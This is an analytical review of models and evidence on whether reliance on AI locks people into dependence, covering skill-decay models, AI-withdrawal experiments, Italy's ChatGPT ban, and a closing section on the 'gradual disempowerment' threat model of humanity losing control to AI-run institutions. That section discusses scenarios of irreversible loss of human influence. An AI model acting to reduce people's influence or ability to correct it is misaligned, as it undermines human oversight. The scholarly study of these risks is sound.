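When skill adapts about as fast as people switch (ρ = 1), the loop in the main example shrinks. Use jumps up when the benefit rises to 0.96 and falls back when it drops to 0.79. Frigerio and colleagues checked this by simulating 4,000 people while raising the benefit in 61 steps and lowering it again. The loop disappears when ρ exceeds about 2.8.

Skill-decay data can be used to express this timescale in days. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) fits a half-life of about 48 days for unpractised cognitive skills to a summary of 53 studies. With that half-life, the loop would disappear if a person's current choice typically predicted their later choices for more than about 190 days. Many people may well keep the same working habits for that long, so the version with the wide loop, from 0.325 to 0.925, seems less realistic.

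Stable habits can also split the population by skill. In another example, c is 1.2, so Γ is negative and AI use has only one stable level, about 40% of people. Average skill is 0.60 however fast people switch. When ρ is 0.03, most people are close to that average. When habits are more stable, with ρ at 3, about 46% of people are in the top tenth of the skill range and 27% are in the bottom tenth, by the approximate formula. A survey would find two peaks in skill, but the population would have only one equilibrium, and people would keep moving between the groups as they changed how they worked.

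Frigerio and colleagues suggest a check that needs only one survey. In their model, the difference in average skill between people who work alone and people who use AI should equal the variance of skill divided by (1 − η)x(1 − x). This would be a useful test of the skill equation, but the relation holds whether the population has one stable state or two, so it cannot show that people are locked in.

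In this model, making AI output more varied barely hastens the takeover but makes it harder to reverse. More variety lowers the penalty for similarity, c, that holds adoption back. With ρ = 1, cutting c from 0.25 to 0.10 moves the upper switching point only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the lower one from 0.79 to 0.65.

### A dependent state at every level of AI

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much bleaker conclusion. They claim that human capability collapses once AI capability passes about 0.85, where 1 is expert level, and that the loss is practically irreversible. Their equations are:

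dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)(γ(K − H) + δD)

H is human capability, D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and K is the capability of the AI. People learn from the tasks they still do, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε means that people with no skill can still start learning again. Delegation spreads when the AI is better than people (K > H), and also through social pressure (δ).

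In the model, full skill without delegation is stable as long as AI capability, K, is below 1. Total dependence, with skill H = 0 and delegation D = 1, is stable at every K. After a small disturbance, delegation returns to 1 at a rate of γK + δ, which is above zero even if K is zero. People would keep delegating even to an AI that could do nothing, because they would have no skill left and would keep copying each other. Making AI less capable therefore cannot reverse total dependence in this model.

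Park and colleagues attribute the irreversibility to the learning term, since people with no skill have nothing to build on. But the dependent state would remain stable even if everyone could relearn at full speed, because nobody practises when D = 1. The delegation equation makes this state stable because it includes no disadvantage of using AI that could outweigh the benefit and the social pressure. Frigerio and colleagues' equation, by contrast, includes the disadvantage of similarity.

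Skill returns in this model if someone takes the AI away. According to the paper, getting from zero to half of full capability would take about 2,000 time units, and a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. But with the paper's values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01), the equation gives about 92 units. The figure of 2,000 is 1/(αε), which doesn't account for learning speeding up as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives 77.8 units for the same ε, which is what the equation gives for people who start at 1% of full capability. Full delegation halves skill in about 23 units at the baseline forgetting rate, so recovery is slower than loss, but not by orders of magnitude.

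### Where the 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues got the threshold of 0.85 by simulating 100 people for 200 steps at 50 values of K and finding where average final capability fell most steeply. That average was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. The threshold is not a fold, because the equations have only one switching point, at K = 1, where the skilled state loses its stability.

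They attribute the drop to random variation, which pushes people across the border between the basins before K reaches 1. The starting point could also explain much of the drop. Every simulation began with about 80% capability and 10% delegation. With the published equations and baseline rates, and no randomness, a population that starts there stays skilled at K = 0.70 but collapses at K = 0.80, because the border has moved past its starting point. The simulations also included occasional AI failures and limited the tasks that AI could take over, both of which raise the threshold, according to the paper. Starting the simulations from 95% capability and 2% delegation would show how much the 0.85 threshold depends on the starting point.

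In the same kind of simulation, with K = 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Both figures are averages over the last 20 of 200 steps, so the practice may have prevented collapse for some people or only delayed it.

To apply the threshold to real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI scores by expert human scores on four tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4's ratio averaged 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 with a lower estimate of its bar-exam result. GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If both the threshold and this conversion are right, heavy users should have been losing their unaided skills for years.

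Park and colleagues fitted a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week for doctors who perform colonoscopies, which gives a rough timetable for that loss. At that rate, a doctor who delegated everything would lose half of the skill in about 35 weeks and 90% in a little over two years. Professions that began to rely heavily on AI in 2023 should therefore show a steep decline in skill by now. If they don't, people may be delegating less than assumed in the model, test scores may overstate how useful AI is at work, or the threshold may be wrong. Park and colleagues say that their values of K are upper limits. They do not say how fast delegation should have spread after GPT-4, so it is hard to treat the passing of the threshold as evidence for or against the model.

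### The fit to school tests

Park and colleagues' main evidence for the model is its fit to mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school test. The OECD average fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. They fitted their skill equation to the seven averages from that period, using smartphone and internet adoption in place of delegation.

This omits the delegation equation and therefore the feedback that creates two stable states. All seven tests also predate GPT-4. Internet adoption only rose over the period, so the data contain no reversal, and a decline of 5.6% is too small to call a collapse.

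The equation beats a straight line by 4.4 units on the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and a logistic curve by 1.7. All the models have two parameters, so a lead of 1.7 means the scores are about 2.3 times as probable under the equation as under the logistic curve. That is weak evidence even for the shape of the decline. By the paper's own account, these seven points also cannot determine the learning rate α.

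A larger comparison used 102 scores from 15 countries and did narrow down the learning rate. The equation explained 94.6% of the variation with three shared parameters. Its Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC, was 521, compared with 541 and 547 for rivals with 30 and 16 parameters (lower is better). But the equation also needs a starting capability for each country, since countries such as Indonesia and Finland started at different levels. Counting those 15 values as parameters would add about 69 to its BIC and make it worse than both rivals. Much of the variation it explains is probably just the lasting difference between high-scoring and low-scoring countries.

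Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their discussion, where they write that current evidence supports their decay rates but not bistability or a critical threshold, and call 0.85 a hypothesis. In the abstract, they write much less cautiously of "quantitative foundations" for governing AI.

### A sharp temptation

Krakauer's model is about one person and one tool. With s for competence and x for the share of steps that the person hands over to the tool, it reads:

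ds/dt = r(1 − x)(T − s) − μxs

dx/dt = βaσ(1 − x) − (α(1 − a) + ε)x

The driver, a, is the tool's availability. Its transparency, T, is the share of its workings that a user can reconstruct. A map has a high T because people can learn the layout from it, while satellite navigation has a low T. The temptation to use the tool is σ = 1/(1 + exp(k(s − 0.5))), which rises as competence, s, falls below 0.5.

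A competent user abruptly becomes dependent when AI availability reaches 0.87, and regains competence only when availability drops to 0.38. Someone who never learned the task becomes dependent as soon as availability exceeds about 0.38. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents.

The hysteresis depends on k, which sets how sharply temptation rises as competence falls. With the baseline k = 12, temptation rises from 8% of its maximum at a competence of 0.7 to 92% at 0.3. With k = 6, it rises from 23% to 77%, and the model has only one stable state at every level of availability. Krakauer cites experiments in which people relied more on external aids as their competence fell, but cites no measurement of k, and those experiments are consistent with either a gradual or a sharp rise.

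Hysteresis also disappears if the skill is hard enough to acquire and maintain. Competence is then lower at every level of AI availability and declines steadily as availability increases, so a person can become dependent on AI without passing a tipping point.

Krakauer adds a population version with a different feedback, in which a tool fails more often when fewer people use it. In his example, the tool never fails if everyone relies on it and fails 60% of the time if nobody does. The population ends up fully dependent if fewer than about 41% of people start with the skill themselves, and fully competent if more do. If the failure rate did not depend on the number of users, one choice would always be better and there would be no tipping point. Baumann and colleagues' model of model collapse assumes the opposite, that AI gets worse as more people use it.

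Krakauer rates the evidence for bistability as moderate and indirect, and notes that it is only correlational. He proposes the right test, which is to raise the tool's availability and then lower it for the same people.

### Dependence as contagion

*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) compares the spread of AI use to an infection. In its model, people can be free of AI, coupled to it or persistently dependent on it. The model has tipping points and lock-in, and there is a risk of runaway dependence unless people pass on the habit less often.

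Contagion alone does not produce hysteresis. In the simplest contagion model, users pass on the habit at a rate p and give it up at a rate q. Once p exceeds q, the share of users settles at 1 − q/p. This share changes without a jump as p and q vary, like the size of a population that collapses without a fold. According to Frigerio and colleagues, the bistability in Solé and colleagues' model comes from coupling the spread of AI to changes in how people think when they are not using it.

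The table compares what creates a second stable state in each model and what would remove it.

| Model | Driver | What creates the second state | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population with shared skill | Benefit of AI | Skill loss outweighs the cost of similarity | A higher cost of similarity, or AI users who retain more skill |
| Population with individual skills | Benefit of AI | The same, but weaker | Skill that adapts about 2.8 times as fast as people switch |
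| Delegation and capability | AI capability | People without skill prefer any AI, and using it has no cost | A large enough cost of using AI |
| Single user | Availability of the tool | Temptation that rises sharply as competence falls | A gentler rise, or a high cost of acquiring the skill |
| Tool that needs users | Share of people with the skill, as a starting point | More users make the tool more reliable | Reliability that does not depend on users |
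| Contagion | Rate at which the habit spreads | Spread coupled to changes in unaided thinking | Spread without that coupling, in the simplest case |

### What could a reversal test add?

These models show that lost practice could lock people into using AI under certain conditions, but not that those conditions hold anywhere. A close match between a model and an observed decline in skill would be only weak evidence of lock-in, because skill also falls in the versions with one stable state.

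Partly reversing the driver would distinguish the models. Suppose a profession adopts AI once its benefit passes 0.96, and the benefit then falls to 0.70, perhaps because the price rises. With shared skill, nearly everyone should keep using AI. With individual skills and ρ = 1, people should go back to working alone. The numbers would differ in a real profession, but more people would still keep using AI with shared skill than with individual skills.

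Removing AI completely is less informative, because skill returns in Frigerio and colleagues' model, in Krakauer's and even in Park and colleagues' equations. Restoring AI afterwards is the informative step. In the main example with shared skill, a dependent population at a benefit of 0.6 could work without AI until average skill passed 0.6, which would take about 63 days with a half-life of 48 days. If AI then returned with the same benefit, a bistable population would keep working without it, while a population with a single stable state would drift back to its old level of use.

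That drift could be slow. In Krakauer's model, if full reliance halves competence in 48 days and availability is 0.6, small departures from the competent state take about five months to shrink by half. A study of a few weeks would therefore be too short. Experiments that withdraw AI and test people once (see "What happens when people lose access to AI?") can help estimate how much skill people lose, but not whether they would stay independent after AI was restored.

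## What happens when people lose access to AI?

People who lose access to AI often do worse at the tasks it helped with, but that may mean only that they have lost a useful tool. Someone who loses her calculator does long division more slowly, whether or not using it has weakened her arithmetic. Dependence lasts only if people's unaided ability or habits stay changed after access ends.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) separates two comparisons that people easily confuse. Comparing a person's performance with and without AI shows how much the tool contributes. To find out whether AI changed the person, researchers have to compare the unaided work of people with different histories of AI use. Suppose a translator scores 90 with AI and 70 without it. If similar translators who never used AI also score 70, her use of AI has done no measurable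 harm. If they score 80, it has lowered her unaided score by about 10 points.

Even the second comparison can mislead over time, because the comparison group's scores may also change. If former AI users stay at 70 while the comparison group falls from 80 to 72 for lack of practice, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2 even though the former users as a group have not recovered. Researchers therefore need to report both groups' scores at each test, as well as the difference.

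### Experiments that take AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online experiments. In the first, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems, either alone or with a GPT-5 chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. The chatbot group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

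A flaw in the study's design could explain much of this gap. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with the chatbot, because weak solvers could copy its answers. If both groups began with the same share of weak solvers, about 44 extra ones stayed in the chatbot group. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the rest of the chatbot group averaged about 75%, the same as the controls.

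Liu and colleagues acknowledged this problem and fixed it in their second experiment by screening people with easy problems before the chatbot appeared. The gap among the remaining 585 people was much smaller, at 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89% among 168 people.

In the second experiment, scores on the final problems varied with how people had used the chatbot. Those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the controls. But people who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, even though they had worked alone just as the controls had. They were probably better or more motivated from the start in a way that the easy screening problems missed, and the people who asked for answers may have been weaker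 or less motivated.

The gaps between the randomised groups are good evidence that a short session with AI can lower unaided performance immediately afterwards. They are weaker evidence of lost skill, because the controls had just practised on similar problems and many of the chatbot users had not. Pay also did not depend on correct answers, so people who had got used to quick answers may have stopped trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that each use of AI makes unaided effort feel more burdensome, which would be a positive feedback, but they did not measure it. They did not retest anyone hours or days later, so their experiments do not show whether performance recovers.

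In an experiment by Vicente and colleagues, described by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 86 medical students practised a diagnostic task, some of them with a simulated AI that was usually right but always wrong about one kind of difficult case. After the advice stopped, the students who had received it kept making the AI's mistake, but did slightly better on cases it had got right. The absence of AI cannot explain this result, because the other students had no AI at that point either, so the mistake probably came from the earlier advice. The published significance tests treat every answer as independent although each student gave many, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

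Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested high-school students in mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did much better in practice than students without AI, but worse in a later exam taken without it. Students with a version designed to tutor them also did much better in practice, and their exam results did not differ detectably from those of students without AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the harm from unrestricted access depended on the statistical method. It was less certain after a correction for the fact that students in the same class tend to resemble each other, which means the number of classes limits how much can be learned from the data. We also cannot tell from a lower exam score whether students catch up once they practise without AI.

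Budzyń and colleagues (2025) observed doctors performing colonoscopies at several centres. They reported that, after AI had become routine, the doctors found fewer adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in examinations without it than before its introduction. This study is more relevant to the claim about lasting dependence than a 15-minute session of fraction problems, because the doctors already had the skill and used AI in their daily work. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients, workload or the choice of cases to examine without AI could explain some of the decline. To measure recovery, researchers would have to follow the same doctors through several months of work without AI.

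A two-month follow-up is feasible. Corbett and Tangen tested whether conversations with an AI could correct misconceptions about psychology, and questioned people immediately afterwards, after ten days and after two months. The benefit over a neutral conversation remained at two months. Their experiment was about learning from AI, but the same schedule would show whether the gaps in Liu and colleagues' experiments last.

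### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Bans can remove AI from people's real work for weeks. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. Two research teams used public activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring or similar countries.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. The 50% figure covers only software releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a given day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

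*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the earlier analysis of Italy's ChatGPT ban with one of more than 36,000 users, and no longer found an overall fall in output. The new analysis covered the four working days before the ban and the four after. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days without ChatGPT, perhaps because its faulty code had been slowing them down.

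Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users for eight weeks before the four-week ban, during it and for four weeks afterwards. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and was still down 8.5% after access returned, although the evidence for this lasting drop is weak.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky's window was too short to capture the effect. But Bonabi and colleagues' own weekly estimates show a fall of about 8% in the first week, which includes the four working days in that window. Differences in the samples, comparison countries and measures of output seem a more likely explanation. The teams also defined experience differently, with Kreitmeir and Raschky counting about half of all users as less experienced.

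It is also unclear how many programmers lost access to AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day after the ban. About 9% more Italians used hidden entry points to the anonymity network Tor that week. Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis for the first week alone to try to rule out an effect of VPNs. They assumed that few people would have started using one by then, but the jump in searches happened during that week.

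GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, also remained available. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in the others. Some programmers switching to Copilot could explain the smaller drop, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The teams disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Europe yet.

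Investors also seem to have expected the ban to hurt Italian firms. According to Washington University in St. Louis, researchers there and in Singapore found harm when they examined the firms' relative stock market value during the ban. Share prices reflect what investors think a tool is worth to a company, so they provide no evidence about employees' skills.

### Outages and suspensions

AI outages usually last only hours. A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) found that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news. Investors were apparently using the chatbot to interpret the news, and some waited or traded less without it.

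*AIDA* (2026) lists 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and matches them with automated trading on two blockchains, Ethereum and Base. During outages, traders' work on new code stalled, but programs already in use kept trading. A firm that relies heavily on AI to write its software can therefore seem unaffected for some time after losing it, so its output in the first few days is a poor measure of its dependence.

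Accounts from users add little, because the people who miss a tool most are also the most likely to post about it. *‘ChatGPT is down’ is the new ‘dog ate my homework’* (Confino, 2023) described students and workers scrambling during outages in July 2023, and *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, an unreviewed preprint, analysed Reddit discussions of an outage in December 2024.

| Study | Time without access | People affected | Comparison | Possible substitutes | Outcome |
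|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Four weeks; main result covers two working days | Italian programmers | Austria and France | VPNs, Copilot | Releases halved, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | Four weeks; study covers four working days | Italian programmers | Austria, France and Spain | VPNs, Copilot | No overall change; less experienced users more active |
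| Bonabi and colleagues | Four weeks, plus four weeks of follow-up | Italian programmers | France and Portugal | VPNs, Copilot | Output down 6.4%, then back to normal |
| Marginal Revolution | Usually hours | Investors | Times without an outage | Other chatbots | Less trading |
| *AIDA* | Usually hours | Automated traders | Programs already in use | Other AI providers | New code stalled; existing programs kept trading |

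Other interruptions have similar limits. When a school bans AI and later lifts the ban, pupils may have kept using it at home. When Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days in 2026, its users could switch to other models. A fall in their output could show how much they preferred Fable 5, but not how well they worked without any AI.

### Why these events are weak tests of lock-in

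The clearest problem by the ecological criteria is that the outages were short compared with the time people may need to relearn skills. The research review behind Krakauer's 48-day half-life for unused skills found almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. If people relearn skills with the same half-life, they would regain about 0.2% of their lost skill in a three-hour outage, about 6% in four days, about 23% in 18 days, and about a third in the four weeks of the Italian ban.

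If programmers were relearning during the ban, their output should have gradually recovered. Bonabi and colleagues estimated weekly output at about 8%, 3%, 1% and 7% below normal. These estimates show no clear trend, but each is uncertain by about 4 percentage points, which could hide a modest recovery.

Italian programmers also had little time to become dependent on ChatGPT before the ban, since OpenAI had released it only four months earlier. Most of them probably still had nearly all the skills they had in 2022. A similar ban in 2026 could have quite different effects, especially on people who learned to program with AI and have never worked without it.

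Substitutes weaken the test further. Programmers with a VPN or Copilot had lost little or no access to AI, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what would happen without it. A comparable lake experiment would cut off the phosphorus from one pipe while others kept supplying it.

The studies also measured output, which is the wrong state variable. Neither team tested programmers without AI or knew who was using it before, during or after the ban. Output after the ban is particularly hard to interpret, because it could return to normal whether people had gone back to AI or had learned to manage without it.

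Even complete data on AI use might not have settled the question. In Frigerio and colleagues' example, a dependent population needs 63 days without AI to avoid going back to it. After four weeks, less than half that time, the dependent population would go back to AI, and so would a population whose only stable state is heavy use.

### How to test for lasting dependence

A good test would start with people of similar skill in the same profession, such as translators. For seven months, half of them would use AI freely and half would work without it. At a half-life of 48 days, heavy users would by then have lost about 95% of the skill they are going to lose. Everyone would then get the same AI at the same price, and the researchers would record how much each person chose to use it. As in other tests for divergence, the groups' AI use should remain different if two stable states exist and converge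 if only one does.

The researchers should follow them for well over a year, because use can take many months to converge, as in Krakauer's model.

A second stage would take AI away from heavy users for 4, 8, 16 or 30 weeks and then give it back. Varying the length serves the same purpose as clearing patches of different sizes on a rocky shore. If the threshold were 63 days, people who lost AI for 4 or 8 weeks should return to heavy use, while those who lost it for 16 or 30 weeks should stay independent. If there were only one stable state, everyone should eventually return to the same level of use. The threshold for a real profession is unknown, but a sharp difference between the shorter and longer removals would be hard to explain without two stable states.

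Researchers should remove people's access to AI in different months, so that those who still have it can serve as a comparison group. Otherwise, a busy season or the release of a better model could be mistaken for an effect of losing AI. The researchers would also have to block other AI tools and check that people were not using them on their own devices.

Because colleagues copy each other, the study should assign whole teams instead of individuals, which requires more participants. If differences between teams account for a tenth of the variation in skill, 800 people in 40 teams of 20 provide about as much information as 276 independent people.

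For the unaided tests, the researchers could test a different random sample of people each month, since frequent testing would give people practice. Paying for correct answers would help to separate lost skill from lost effort. The correct answer should also vary between test cases. In a study of 289 medical students by Cabitza and Vicente, the correct diagnosis in every relevant case was "positive", so students who had only become more likely to say "positive" would have looked more skilled.

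In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) modelled people who copy more successful colleagues and found that groups with the same average skill and AI use can end up in opposite states. Suppose two groups each have an average skill of 0.5, half the people in each use AI, and AI-assisted work is worth 0.6. In one group, the people working alone have a skill of 0.9, so they do better than the AI users and others start to copy them. In the other group, everyone has a skill of 0.5, so the AI users do better and AI use rises. Researchers should therefore report the skills of users and non-users separately, along with how widely skill varies among the non-users.

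In the same model, whether people return to independent work depends on how fast they relearn the skill, not on how fast they lost it. Studies of deskilling, such as the one in colonoscopy, can help estimate the rate of loss. Measuring the rate of relearning requires testing people repeatedly after they lose access to AI, and this rate may differ a lot between tasks such as spotting adenomas and translating contracts.

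A result would apply only to the AI and price studied. Even if all the translators returned to the same level of use, two stable states might still exist when AI is cheaper or better. Repeating the second stage at two or three prices would show whether the level of use changes gradually or jumps, and whether it jumps at the same price when the price rises as when it falls.

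## Can a tipping claim about a whole civilization be tested?

Researchers can test parts of a tipping claim about a whole civilization, but they can't test all of it the way they would test translators, because that experiment needs dozens of similar teams and there is only one civilization. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, makes the most detailed claim at this scale, which is about people losing their influence over society step by step as AI takes over their work and decisions.

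*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what firms sell. (Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century.) Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator's police can refuse an order. Customs and ideologies have needed people to spread them, so the most destructive ones tended to die out with their followers. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system does what its operator wants. Competition keeps the process going, because a firm or an army that insists on human decisions may lose to a faster rival.

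### Does the argument need two stable states?

The argument includes positive feedback within the economy and between the economy, culture and the state. People who expect AI to take over a job stop training for it, which makes the switch to AI more likely. Companies that earn money from AI can spend it on changing laws and public opinion in AI's favour. Attempts to fix the problem can make it worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it becomes less dependent on taxes from its citizens and they become more dependent on its payments.

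Kulveit and colleagues also claim that the loss could be "effectively irreversible", because people would lose the means to correct it, such as strikes, meaningful votes and the threat of revolt.

"Gradual Disempowerment" does not claim that society has two stable states. It lists thresholds and tipping points among its questions for future research, but its argument does not depend on them. If AI stays cheap and capable, institutions will continue to need people less, just as a lake stays turbid while its nutrient load stays high. People could therefore lose influence permanently even if each level of AI capability allowed only one stable state.

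A two-state version of the claim also requires that, with the same AI available, a society whose people still hold power could limit AI's role and keep that power, but one whose people had lost it could not win it back. This is plausible because power helps people protect their power, but that advantage has to outweigh the pressure from competitors who accept no limits.

Measuring influence is also difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way ever to restore it. It places influence on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not calibrate the scale, and it notes that people have to judge which forms of influence matter. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority or explicit goals, so it is not obvious where to measure its control. The driver is also a problem,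 because a single firm can treat AI capability as external, but for a civilization it depends on what firms and governments invest.

### What the critics dispute

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedbacks that make matters worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that countries with different institutions respond differently. He thinks serious social conflict is more likely than a gradual decline. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to prevent it.

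Another objection is that people who own obedient AI systems could have them invest, bargain and campaign on their behalf. On this view, the real dangers are AI that disobeys and a small group of owners who take all the power. Defenders reply that most AI will serve companies and ministries, whose interests can differ from those of the people nominally in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, accepts one of its main points, that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive and would lose that constraint if AI made human labour obsolete.

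A third reply is that one system can correct another, for example through laws that protect workers. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* answers that each correction sounds reasonable on its own, but AI also makes the correcting system less dependent on people. These disputes are largely about whether reinforcing feedbacks are stronger than opposing ones, and nobody has measured either at this scale.

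### One world and one record

Suppose that everyone agreed on a measure, such as the share of important decisions made by AI, x. Over ten years x rises from 1% to 99%, while the advantage of AI over human work, u, rises steadily from 0 to 1. Here are two explanations:

steep response: x = 1/(1 + exp(−9.2(u − 0.5)))

spread over time: dx/dt = 0.92x(1 − x), with t in years

Both equations give exactly the same curve from the same starting value, although AI's advantage determines x in the first and plays no part in the second. A model with a fold could also follow this curve upward, with its return point at, say, u = 0.2. The explanations differ only in what would happen if AI lost some of its advantage.

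| Explanation for the rise | What happens if AI's advantage returns to its level halfway through |
|---|---|
| Fold | AI keeps making nearly all decisions |
| Steep response | AI's share returns to 50% |
| Long transient | AI's share stays high for a long time, then falls |
| Steady trend unrelated to the advantage | AI's share continues on its previous course |

Measuring more often along the same curve would not solve this problem. If we divide x and u into ten levels each, there are 100 combinations, but a record in which both only rise can pass through at most 19. Bistability is a claim about combinations off that path, such as a high share of AI decisions when AI has little advantage. Small ups and downs in the driver provide some information about nearby combinations, but not about distant ones.

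There is also no comparison world in which AI stayed at its 2020 level, so anything else that changed in those years could have contributed. Familiar statistics such as wages could be misleading. In a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

### Smaller units

There are many firms, professions and countries, so they can be compared with one another. If similar firms with access to the same AI settled into different levels of use, and stayed there after their staff had turned over, that would be evidence that firms have two stable states. But the firms have to be similar to begin with, and a firm that adopts AI early may also have better managers or more routine work.

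Because firms affect one another, studying them individually can mislead researchers about a whole economy. CBS News gives the example of a hammer maker that would rather keep its workers but has to replace them because a rival's robots make cheaper hammers. A researcher who compared the two companies might conclude that human work had failed on its merits, when it failed only because the rival had switched. A firm that abandons AI can also hire people whom other firms trained, which would be impossible if every firm had stopped training. One firm's easy return is therefore weak evidence that a whole economy could return.

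For countries, Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jan Kulveit says such states tend to be authoritarian for this reason. The comparison could support one step in the argument, that a government's source of income affects how it treats its citizens. But some oil states may have been authoritarian before they found oil, and all of them still need human officials and soldiers.

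Oil also allows a test that the simple comparison doesn't, because its price rises and falls and most producing countries have little control over it. Researchers could check whether governments that became less accountable as oil income rose became more accountable when it fell, and at what level of income. Politics may change more slowly than prices, so researchers would need lasting changes in income to distinguish hysteresis from lag.

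Different rules in the United States, the European Union and China could eventually allow a similar comparison for AI. Jedlička expects such differences to last, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to pressure countries that restrict AI. Even if individual countries tipped abruptly, the world total could rise gradually, as the total for a group of uneven ponds does.

### Local reversals and history

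A hospital or a government department could stop using AI and see whether its staff regain control of their work. Most bans and outages so far have been too short and too incomplete to test this. Longer trials should track the direction of recovery as well as its speed. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a model in which people's capacity to adapt keeps falling even after AI use returns to its original level, if earlier exposure pushed that capacity below a threshold. Recovery then requires additional measures, such as apprenticeships or protected time for practice.

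This suggests a trial with two groups. One would only reduce its use of AI, while the other would also retrain. If the first group improved slowly, slow adjustment would be enough to explain the delay. If the first group kept getting worse while the retrained group recovered and did not relapse after the retraining ended, two stable states would be a much better explanation. The result would apply only to an organisation surrounded by others that had kept their skills or their AI.

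Historical cases can show that a mechanism exists. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. These cases support his claim that disruptive technology provokes resistance, but he concedes that their direct effects were often short-lived. The cases don't show that resistance would be strong enough to stop disempowerment.

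Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed educated workers and democracy followed about two generations later. If this account is right, people can regain influence when a state needs them again, which is some evidence against permanent lock-in. The delay also suggests that a fair test might take decades. A proper study would have to include autocracies that educated their people and stayed autocratic, since choosing only those that became democracies creates the same bias as studying only ecosystems that collapsed.

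The larger difficulty with historical evidence is that every past society depended on human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues cite this dependence to explain why past recoveries may be no guide to the future. It also means history contains no example of the catastrophe they predict.

### Measuring the feedbacks

Researchers could estimate how strongly each system affects the others and combine the results. Suppose AI directly costs people 10 points of influence in each of the economy, culture and the state. Every point lost in one area then causes a further loss of k points in each of the other two. The total loss in each area, L, is:

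L = 10 + 2kL, so L = 10/(1 − 2k)

With k = 0.3 the loss stops at 25 points, and with k = 0.4 it stops at 50. At k = 0.5 or higher, each round of losses is at least as large as the last, and the losses continue until something outside the equation stops them. A modest error in k can therefore change the conclusion from a loss that stops to one that doesn't stop on its own.

Studying the areas in pairs could also miss a runaway loss. With k = 0.6, two areas alone would settle at a loss of 25 points each, but all three together would keep losing influence. If each lost point also provoked enough resistance to win back half a point, the three would settle at a loss of 33 points each. Jedlička in effect objects that the scenarios leave out this resistance. Even a runaway loss would show only that the present state was unstable. Evidence for a second stable state would also have to show what keeps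 influence low afterwards.

### A financial market as a smaller case

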